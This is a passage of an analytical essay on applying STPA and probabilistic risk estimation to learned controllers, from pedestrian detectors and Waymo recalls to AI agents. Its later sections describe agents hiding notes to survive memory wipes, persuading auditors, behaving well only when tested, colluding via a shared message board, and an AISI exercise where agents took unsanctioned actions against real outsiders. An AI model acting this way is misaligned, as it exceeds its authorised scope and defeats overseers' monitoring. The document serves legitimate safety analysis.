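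This extra detail requires another number, and somebody has to justify the 20%. Assuming that it stays the same every minute is convenient but doubtful, since an operator who has ignored the gauge for four minutes may well ignore it for a fifth. The label "dynamic" can also mislead. Utne and colleagues note that most dynamic networks are static models whose inputs analysts refresh at intervals. Such a network can track changes in the weather, but it still has no feedback from the operator's actions to the pressure.

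The other remedy is to simulate the loop outside the network. Utne and colleagues suggest using a mathematical model of the ship to predict its future states from its present position and a planned set of commands, then feeding those states into the risk network. They don't build this, but they point to a simpler tool already used on ships that hold their position with thrusters. It calculates whether the ship could stay in place after any single failure in its thrusters or power supply, but it assumes static conditions and includes no risk model.

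For the vessel, an analyst could simulate thousands of stuck valves, with the pressure, the software and the operator interacting in each run, and use the fraction of runs that end in overpressure as the entry in the network's table. The simulation has to include the software's actual reporting rule. If it assumes that the software reports valve positions correctly, thousands of runs will produce a precise figure for a vessel without the flaw.

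## Measuring the error rate of a learned controller

A simulation of the vessel can include the reporting rule because the rule is readable in the code. A learned controller has no such rule to read, because its behaviour comes from training on data. Consider a neural network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images. Its developers don't write down what a pedestrian looks like. They train it on many labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until it labels nearly all of them correctly.

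The finished network still gets some pictures wrong even when the camera works and the computer runs the network exactly as trained. The same picture produces the same mistake every time and in every copy of the network, so the mistake behaves like a design flaw. Yet engineers routinely measure what share of pictures a network gets wrong, which makes learned controllers a hard case for the view that design flaws have no probabilities.

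Learned controllers also weaken the advice to fix a flaw instead of measuring it. Developers can retrain a network on the pictures it got wrong, but they don't expect to remove every error, and the retrained network may make new ones.

### From missed pedestrians to unsafe control actions

Suppose a car brakes automatically when its detector detects a pedestrian in its path, and the detector misses 1% of pedestrians. Most misses do no harm, because the pedestrian is far away and the detector has time to try again. An STPA of the car might include the unsafe control action *the controller does not brake when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars at dusk*. In that context, the detector doesn't have time to try again.

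To get from errors to unsafe control actions, the analyst adds up the contexts:

rate of unsafe control actions = Σ P(context) × P(error in that context) × P(the error makes the action unsafe)

In this invented example, the dusk context makes up 2% of demands, and the detector misses 20% of the pedestrians in it.

| Context | Share of demands | Pedestrians missed | Misses per 1,000 demands | Unsafe control actions per 1,000 demands |
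|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out at dusk | 2% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Everything else | 98% | 0.6% | 6 | 0 |
| All demands | 100% | 1% | 10 | 4 |

A buyer can't infer the four unsafe actions from the overall accuracy of 99%, and could even choose the worse product by relying on that figure. A rival detector that misses only 0.7% of pedestrians overall, but 30% of those at dusk, would cause six unsafe actions per 1,000 demands.

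The analyst can also use the contexts from the STPA to decide where to test. A thousand demands drawn at random would include about 20 at dusk. If the detector missed four of those, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate at dusk would run from 6% to 44%. A thousand staged trials at dusk with 200 misses would narrow this to between 18% and 23%. The analyst would then need a separate source, such as driving logs, for the share of demands that occur at dusk, taken here as 2%. An error in that share matters as much as an error in the miss rate, since doubling either one doubles the rate of unsafe actions.

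### What a run of clean tests can show

A good detector may pass every trial in a context. The earlier calculation for 299 clean tests then reduces to a simple rule. With no failures in n independent trials, the true error rate p has this 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3 / n

One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The rule applies to each context separately. To show that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians at dusk, the testers need about 3,000 trials at dusk without a miss. If they drew demands at random, they would have to run 150,000 to get that many at dusk.

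The same rule gives the three billion failure-free hours calculated earlier for a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing therefore can't establish reliability at this level. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, and added that the other usual evidence, such as good development practice and experience with similar products, is too weak to make up the difference.

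More modest targets are achievable. In the Idaho reactor tests, Brookhaven and Idaho National Laboratories examined the control system of an experimental loop. According to *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (Antonescu and Lai, 2015), the researchers ran 10,000 simulated demands, and in one, the system failed to shut the loop down when it should have. They repeated that case about 100 times and never saw the failure again. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) gives the full account.

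The upper bound is 3 in 10,000 if the analyst leaves out that one run and 4.7 in 10,000 if the analyst counts it. A good argument for counting it is that a repeat of the same scenario may not have been the same demand, because a demand, as *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability* explains, includes the system's internal state and the history of its inputs. A reason to leave it out is that the fault may have been in the test equipment. Either bound is good enough to use in a risk assessment, although the tests did not cover failures of the hardware or the operating system.

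### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide by far the largest test of learned controllers in public use. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves safer than people. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule above, a fleet would need

3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

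without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

That distance no longer looks impractical. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, so it can't claim to have passed the test. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, whoever was at fault. Researchers therefore compare less severe crashes, which happen often enough to measure.

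The newest peer-reviewed comparison is a Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. It uses human crash rates from police crash records and state mileage data, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with an injury, with a serious injury, and with an airbag deployment. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with an injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

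Over the longer distance, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 82%, with an interval of about 79% to 85% based on the crash counts, if the human rate is exact. For serious injuries the reduction is 95%, but the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

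Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers across four cities. The comparison covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

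A fair objection to these studies is that the average human drives an older car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that partly answers this objection. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. It is harder to answer the objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that driverless cars often travel empty, so a collision has fewer people to injure. This inflates the reduction in injuries but not the reduction in crashes.

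So these cars clearly have a crash rate, and somebody has estimated it, but an overall rate combines crashes with very different causes. By Waymo's own figures, its injury crashes at intersections are down 96%, while its rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares this mix of crash types across all the companies that report driverless crashes to the regulator. The comparison doesn't need mileage data, but without it, it can't show whether any type of crash has become rarer.

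### A flaw that caused no crashes

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. Waymo filed a defect report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. That report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes how a car would slow or stop for a bus with its red lights flashing, then set off again before the lights went out or the stop arm folded away.

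No part had failed. Waymo had designed the software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had been in place for some time without causing this behaviour before a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then wrongly classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the way. In STPA terms, the unsafe control action was driving on while the bus's stop arm was out, and the main cause was a process model that wrongly represented the car as an obstruction.

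The flaw was present in all 3,067 vehicles with the software, and Waymo linked it to 12 police citations. It caused no collisions, so it did not affect any crash rate. NHTSA opened its investigation in October because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. By then, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was driving about two million more each week.

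Measurement was still useful here, because a different rate revealed the flaw. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm extended. That is an error rate for one hazardous context, as the sum over contexts requires.

The denominator for that rate should be encounters with stopped school buses, because dividing by miles makes the rate look negligible. The release was in wide use for about eight weeks, or some 16 million miles, so 12 citations come to less than one per million miles. If the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses in that time, however, it was cited at 0.6% of them, and the true share of violations would be higher because the police don't see every one. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents that the school district had documented in Austin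 alone.

Waymo updated every car by 17 November, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

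This is the same unsafe control action with a different cause. The software fix made the car prioritize staying put over clearing the way, which can't help if a person tells the car there is no active bus. An analyst who had set the rate to zero after the recall would have treated the first loss scenario as the only one. An STPA that included the remote assistant as a controller would have had a good chance of listing the second.

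In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated all its cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, so the cars encountered fewer stopped school buses than they would have in the same number of school months.

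### What makes a measured rate unreliable

As with the vessel's software, a change in the conditions of use, which engineers call distribution shift, can change a measured rate even if the software stays the same. In the pedestrian example, a move to a city where 6% of demands come at dusk would raise the unsafe actions from 4 to 12 per 1,000. A detector trained on dry roads might also miss more pedestrians in the rain.

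Rare conditions can stay out of the data for years. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo software dating back to March 2022 that could slow a car for a flooded road without stopping it. The report describes one event, in April 2026, when an empty car detected the water and kept going at reduced speed. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads when those roads might flood. This doesn't change the error rate in a flood, but it reduces the share of demands that involve one, as long as somebody can predict the floods.

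Errors also tend to come in groups, so calculations that assume independent trials can be badly wrong. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of camera frames, and the car fails to brake only if it misses five frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the car would fail to brake for one pedestrian in ten billion. But if one pedestrian in 200 wears a coat that the detector can't pick out in any frame, the failure rate is at least one in 200, about 50 million times as high. For the same reason, 30,000 test frames that show only 300 different pedestrians are closer to 300 trials than to 30,000. If the detector misses no one in those frames, the test supports an upper bound of about 1% on the share of pedestrians it would miss, not 0.01%.

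Cars that run the same software also share their errors. Waymo (2024) describes how two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. The truck was being towed backwards at an odd angle, and both cars had wrongly predicted how it would move. Shared errors occurred again on a larger scale in 2026, when cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five such events on one day in April and seven on one day in May.

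An insurer who assumed that these events were independent would badly underestimate the chance of many happening on the same day. The usual confidence intervals, including those Waymo publishes, rest on the same assumption. It has probably done little harm for injury crashes so far, since most seem to have separate causes, but a single storm or faulty software release could cause many at once.

Software updates cause a different problem, because each one creates a new controller with hardly any record. Waymo's 271 million miles cover many releases, and the release with the school bus flaw drove only about 16 million of them. Even if that release had caused no serious injuries, an analyst using its record alone could claim an upper bound of only 3/16, or 0.19, per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. To claim a lower bound, the analyst has to argue that the new release is at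 least as good as the old ones. That may well be true of most updates, but this one made the cars' behaviour around school buses worse.

Finally, testers can count an error only if the labels define it as one. A detector could recognise every school bus and stop arm and get a perfect score, even if a later decision made the car drive on. Sometimes the labels leave out the hazard. When an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, federal investigators found that its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. A test set built on the same assumption would have shown no problem. More test data can't correct this until somebody notices the omission, and STPA is one way to look for it.

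### Robustness weighted by use

Testing a network on a set of pictures shows how it handles those pictures, but the ones it is given in use will be slightly different. Some researchers therefore also test the network's robustness, meaning whether it gives the same answer when a picture changes slightly, for instance in noise or brightness.

A plain robustness score has the same weakness as plain accuracy, because it gives equal weight to situations that the network meets every day and those it will hardly ever meet. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2023), Yi Dong and colleagues correct this with the operational profile. They divide the possible inputs into many small cells, estimate how often the next input will fall into each, and estimate what share of the cell the network gets wrong:

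P(error on the next input) = Σ Qᵢ × λᵢ

Qᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell that the network misclassifies. Suppose one cell receives 1% of inputs and the network misclassifies 0.1% of it, while another receives 0.001% of inputs and the network misclassifies half of it. The first contributes 0.00001 to the error rate and the second 0.000005, so the first accounts for twice as many errors even though the network is far less reliable in the second.

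This is the earlier formula for the probability of failure on demand, with estimates for small regions in place of individual demands. It uses the test data better than a pass rate does, because a picture near the limit of what the network can handle raises the estimated probability of failure even if the network got that picture right.

The method depends on assumptions that are difficult to check for camera images. Every input in a cell must have the same correct answer, so the cells have to be tiny, and there are far more cells than test pictures. The analyst has to estimate the profile across all the empty cells. Small changes to a picture also poorly represent the changes that matter most on a road. For example, changing a pedestrian's coat from light to dark is more than a small change to the picture, and may put it in a cell for which nobody has data.

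The result also measures how often the controller misclassifies, not how often harm follows. An analyst using STPA findings still has to work out which errors make a control action unsafe. It seems best to apply the method within each hazardous context and then add up the results, as in the pedestrian example.

### STPA for systems that learn

Analysts have applied STPA to learned controllers for about a decade, mostly without trying to measure anything. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, with driverless cars the most common subject. Nearly all the studies ended in a list of safety requirements. According to the survey's table, only four also produced test cases, which an analyst would need to estimate an error rate in each context. One study combined STPA with a method for estimating human reliability, for use in a probabilistic risk assessment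 of autonomous ships.

Qi and colleagues point out that most of the studies model the system only in operation, although a network's error may originate in data collection or training. They also note that all of the studies treat the network as a single component. Their version, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for each stage of development, from data preparation to deployment, and represents the network's individual layers.

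The first addition looks useful for measurement. For the car with the pedestrian detector, the people who collect training pictures count as a controller, and one of their unsafe control actions might be *the team does not collect pictures taken at dusk when the car will drive at dusk*. Anyone can check for this by counting the dusk pictures. A shortage would justify testing the detector heavily at dusk before the car goes on the road, and collecting more dusk pictures could help fix it.

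The benefit of modelling the layers is less clear. Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on an automatic braking system and compared the result with an earlier STPA of such a system. They reasoned that including more control actions in the model may lead to more unsafe control actions and causes. It probably does, but a longer list is not necessarily a better one, and an engineer who learns that an error arises in a particular layer may still be able to correct it only by retraining the whole network.

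### Which objections survive

Leveson claims that a design flaw has no probability, that nobody could estimate one, and that the number would do harm. The reply about random demands already counted against the first claim. Learned controllers refute it in practice, because people have measured how often these controllers go wrong in use, even though their software is fixed.

The claim about estimation holds for some findings but fails when the STPA identifies the context, testers can stage it thousands of times, and the analyst has logs of how often it occurs. Missing pedestrians at dusk is one such finding. Driving past a stopped school bus is another, once someone has counted how often vehicles encounter one. For these findings, an analyst can put a measured rate into a fault tree or a Bayesian network with about as much confidence as a valve's failure rate, as long as the software and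 the conditions of use stay the same.

The claim still holds for failure rates near one in a billion hours and for hazards that nobody has listed. Waymo's total crash rate includes crashes caused by unknown flaws, so it gives a reasonable estimate of the combined harm from those flaws so far. But we can't use it to predict what any one flaw will do in a future software version.

The evidence on harm is mixed. A company could easily have concluded from an 82% reduction in injury crashes that a few traffic citations didn't matter. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. The company had sent out the software fix a month before that decision, after its engineers noticed that a rate had gone up.

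## Estimating likelihoods for general-purpose AI systems

A driverless car has one task, and its owner can count how often it does that task badly. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, will attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Developers also run these models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. Safety analysts have started to apply STPA to agents, mostly without numbers. Other researchers have quantified the harm that AI could do, but most of them used methods other than STPA.

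### STPA on an AI research agent

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent can read and change the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it can be trusted. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work, and a human auditor reviews anything that seems suspicious. Software called the scaffold passes requests between them and wipes the agent's memory between tasks, and a security team can shut everything down. Mylius concentrates on one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and the hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.

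Mylius lists the company's control actions, asks how each could be unsafe, and works out loss scenarios for four of the answers:

- The security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown, because managers want to finish urgent research.
- The scaffold sends the command to wipe the agent's memory, but a bug stops it from working and nothing checks the result.
- The auditor approves a malicious piece of work because the agent has persuaded the auditor that it is harmless.
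- The agent hides notes to itself in files it is allowed to edit, so it can pick up where it left off after each wipe.

The memory bug is nearly the same as the pressure vessel's reporting flaw. The scaffold treats the memory as empty because it has sent the command to clear it, just as the vessel's software treats valve 1 as open because it has sent the command to open it.

Mylius wants developers to use such scenarios to check a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for gaps, and to decide which capabilities to test and what to monitor. Developers who release a model without a strong safety case could still use the scenarios in a risk assessment, where they should be better than inputs from an unstructured discussion. But Mylius doesn't say how likely any scenario is. Teams can prioritise scenarios by tracing each one to the hazards that worry them most. Expert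 judgments in words rather than numbers may suit a field that has little data and where harms could be very severe.

The analysis makes explicit several causes that an earlier safety case for the same set-up left out. This is only modest evidence for STPA, because the earlier safety case was a sketch that was not presented as complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

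### Why one team declined to quantify loss of control

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a similar agent, which writes code inside a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

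They considered quantitative modelling but decided against it for three reasons. There is no established way to break loss of control into quantifiable steps. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no historical rate. Tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, are still too immature to supply the inputs. They also decided against fault trees, partly because control might be lost gradually, with no clear starting event.

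The analysis used STPA with two related methods. One looks for gaps in documents that describe how an organisation is supposed to run a system. It showed that the published safety frameworks name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. The STPA itself found ways for a correct decision to come too late. For example, an order to stop the agent could be held up for approval while the agent keeps running.

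The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. Its findings matter most for calculating a probability. One is that a company's controls can weaken together. Staff under pressure to work faster grant more exceptions, switch off alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review each change less carefully as the number of changes grows. Each adjustment is reasonable by itself, but they all reduce the safety margin. Another finding is that a new model can arrive overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.

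Carlucci and colleagues also refuse to rank their findings, because they think likelihoods based only on public documents would give a false impression of precision. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident records and its reviewers' workload. Their objection is partly about access to data, so it might weaken if a developer did the analysis itself.

A historical rate for catastrophes is hard to trust because there are no precedents. By the 3/n rule, three years without a catastrophe would show only that the rate is below about one a year. The case for counting smaller events, such as an agent acting beyond its instructions, is stronger because testers have now recorded some.

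### Splitting a cyber attack into steps

SaferAI, a research organisation, has built the most detailed numerical models of harm from AI. They cover cyber attacks in which criminals and governments use AI. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI co-wrote both this work and the loss-of-control paper, so the two don't come from opposing groups. Carlucci and colleagues think cyber misuse is better suited to numerical estimates, since defenders have decades of records and a standard list of the steps in an attack.

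Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each one multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

To calculate the probability that an attack succeeds, they split it into steps, such as getting into the network and moving between machines. They assume the attacker has to complete every step, so they multiply together the probabilities of the steps, each given success in the one before it.

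Small changes to the factors can multiply into a large change in expected damage. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the expected damage would be about $506 million a year, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.06.

Murray and colleagues used police and industry data, case studies and a review by a specialist to estimate the probabilities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. To estimate the effect of AI, they used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. In a version of the Delphi exercise, they asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve a particular problem and every easier one, and to estimate each factor in that case. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible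 values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

This takes a lot of work. One model needed 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 specialists the researchers approached took part. Those nine gave estimates for a single model, which covered ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other models, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for anything implausible.

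The estimates vary widely. On the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps, within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. The humans' distribution was so skewed that its average was higher than at least three quarters of its simulated outcomes.

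Some of the results also seem to come from the method. The AI of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine models but reduced it in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that specialists can see which factor they disagree about. The gap over quantities is a good example of this.

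### Likelihood in bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) aim to cover many more kinds of harm, including loss of control, and accept rougher estimates in exchange. They argue that the usual method of combining component failure rates doesn't suit a neural network, because nobody can divide it into parts with known failure rates. The network may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

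The assessor begins with what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and asks what harm would become possible if each feature alone were as strong as it plausibly could be. The assessor then traces how the feature could harm people, society or the natural world, and places the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The assessor chooses the bands by judgment, using test results and tables of reference examples as aids, and a workbook combines them into a report card. Like STPA, the method covers harm from a system that works well, such as an agent that competently carries out a dangerous plan.

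A band shows the assessor's uncertainty better than a figure like 3.7%, but the range widens as the probabilities of the steps in a path are multiplied. If a path has four steps and the assessor puts each between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. If the errors in the four steps are independent, some will cancel out, but the middle 95% of the range still covers a factor of about 170. The errors will not cancel out if the assessor is too optimistic about all four steps for the same reason.

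### Using an STPA scenario as the skeleton

An STPA scenario can supply much of the structure these models need. Mylius's memory scenario could become a sequence of five steps:

1. The memory wipe fails.
2. The agent collects sensitive information over several tasks.
3. It tries to send the information out.
4. The monitors and the auditor miss the attempt.
5. The security team doesn't shut the agent down in time.

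The company can check the first step by testing the wipe, estimate the fourth by planting fake attempts and counting how many get through, and estimate the fifth by running drills. The second and third steps depend on what the agent is inclined to do when it has the chance, and Carlucci and colleagues say measurements of such inclinations are too immature. A probability for the whole scenario would therefore be no more reliable than the guess for those two steps.

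The company can still estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed. Suppose the monitors and the auditor miss 30 of 300 planted attempts, and the drills show that the security team is too late half the time. About 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of attempts would then succeed, however rare attempts are. This calculation assumes that an attempt occurs, like setting an event in a fault tree to true, so claims that the agent is trustworthy can't lower the figure.

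However, that figure goes out of date when the controls weaken together. If a busy year raises the miss rate to 20% and the share of late shutdowns to 75%, then 15% of attempts succeed, three times as many. A company that repeated only the drills would calculate 7.5% and notice only a quarter of the increase. The second copy of the agent may also have the same blind spots as the agent it monitors, or may even cooperate with it. Planted attempts written by people won't show how it treats an attempt by another copy of itself.

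Some STPA findings don't fit into a sequence of steps. If nobody at a company has the authority to restrict an AI agent, that weakness affects every scenario, so it makes little sense to give it a probability as a single step.

### Ten runs out of 122

Suppose an STPA of a tool-using agent contains this unsafe control action: *the agent acts on an outside person's or organisation's systems when its task does not authorise it to*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has some unplanned evidence of how often this happens. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge inside a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world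 harm.

Ten out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. An analyst might be tempted to enter 0.08 in a Bayesian network and move on, but AISI ran seven different models, and they behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | Under 1% to 15% |
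| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 14% |

The 8% depends on how many runs each model got. If AISI had divided the runs equally among the seven models, the same rates would have produced about 3%. Someone planning to use Mythos 5 under these conditions should start from 21%. The results provide very little information about the other five models, which had only about nine runs each. Pooling the two named models gives 10 out of 78, or 13%, which matches neither model's rate.

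Even the separate intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent. AISI reports that one agent left messages and accounts online for others working on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used them. Most of the unsanctioned actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. In the extreme case where one run led to the other eight, AISI would have observed Mythos 5 starting such activity only once.

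The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed open internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block cyber attacks, to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even with correct instructions.

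To apply the rate elsewhere, an analyst would need to sum over contexts, as in the pedestrian example. Suppose a company gives its agents a million tasks a year, and one in 1,000 resembles AISI's test, with a blocked route to the goal, open internet access and no filters. At 21%, those 1,000 tasks would produce about 210 unsanctioned actions a year, or anywhere from 110 to 350 using the interval. If the rate in the other 999,000 tasks is only one in 10,000, they would add about 100 more. Showing that their rate is no higher than that would take about 30,000 runs without an unsanctioned action. The company might also be wrong by a factor of ten about how many of its tasks resemble the test.

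The rate in ordinary use could be higher than 21%, even though AISI's conditions were permissive. An agent in ordinary use may work for longer than one in a test, and some of its users may be trying to make it misbehave. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely this behaviour is in other settings.

### Why a measured rate may not last

Unlike a valve on a test bench, an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Out of 300 clean runs, only 30 show how it acts when it thinks the task is real, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 10% instead of 1%. The tester usually won't know which 30 they are. Believing it is in a test can also make an agent behave worse, for example if it does something reckless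 because it mistakes a real website for part of an exercise. AISI's evidence on what its agents believed is mixed so far.

Adversaries cause a different problem. The formula for the probability of failure on demand weights each situation by how often it comes up. That works for a relief valve because nobody chooses the situations it faces, but attackers can choose what they ask a public AI model. If one request in ten million gets past the model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it. But once an attacker finds that request and shares it, it may come up thousands of times a day. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that attackers have already got past the safeguards, and estimating how many attackers there are and what they gain. That suits a model of misuse, but it can't show how much the safeguards help.

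Rates also stop being valid when the model changes. AISI's rates of 21% and 3% came from two different models on the same kind of challenge. Murray and colleagues tie their estimates to benchmark scores so that an analyst can look up the risk for a newer model. But once a model solves every problem in the benchmark, the estimates can't rise any further, even if the risk does.

Finally, many copies of one model can go wrong together, especially if they can communicate, as some of the agents in AISI's exercise did. Suppose a company evaluates 1,200 copies of one agent on the same task. The company thinks the agents can't communicate, but they find a message board they can all use, and 700 of them join an attack on an outside organisation.

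An analyst who had beforehand given each agent an independent 1% chance of joining an attack would have expected about 12 to join, and more than 30 would have been extremely unlikely. Another analyst might also have expected 12 on average but assumed that the agents would act together, with 700 attacking in about one evaluation out of 58 and none in the rest. Only the second forecast would have given anyone a reason to prepare for hundreds of agents attacking at once.

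The same mistake can be made after an incident. Seven hundred out of 1,200 agents is 58%, and a standard formula for independent trials gives a 95% interval of 56% to 61%. But the agents are not independent, because they share a model, a task and a message board. They amount to one incident, and in the next group of 1,200, none or all of them could easily join an attack.

### Sorting the findings

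An analyst can sort the STPA findings for an agent by what evidence is obtainable. Testers can measure a rate for a finding if they can recreate its context many times, recognise the bad outcome, and expect the agent to behave much the same in use. If they can't, but the finding is a claim that could turn out true or false, experts can give it a degree of belief. Other findings are better handled by requiring a control, because the weakness is already visible, the fix takes little effort, or the harm would be too serious to wait for an estimate.

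| Finding | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The monitors miss an attempt to send data out. | Measured rate | Testers can plant attempts and count the misses. |
| The auditor approves bad work that comes with a persuasive explanation. | Measured rate | Testers can mix known bad work into the auditor's queue. |
| The agent goes beyond its task when the permitted route is blocked. | Measured rate, for one model and set-up | AISI's runs show that the behaviour is frequent enough to count. |
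| The agent behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. | Degree of belief | A clean test is what both a safe agent and a deceptive one would produce. |
| Managers delay a shutdown to finish urgent research. | Degree of belief | A drill doesn't recreate the commercial pressure. |
| Nothing confirms that the memory wipe has worked. | Required control | The gap is visible in the design. |
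| Nobody has the authority to restrict the agent. | Required control | The company can appoint someone. |
| A new model starts work under monitoring calibrated to the old one. | Required control | The company can delay the switch until it has tested the monitors. |

Timing can make a control necessary whatever the probabilities are. Carlucci and colleagues found a 30-minute delay in the monitoring that public documents describe. If an agent can do serious damage in five minutes, a monitor that reports after 30 minutes can't prevent it, even if it never misses anything, so the company needs something that blocks the action until a person or another program approves it.

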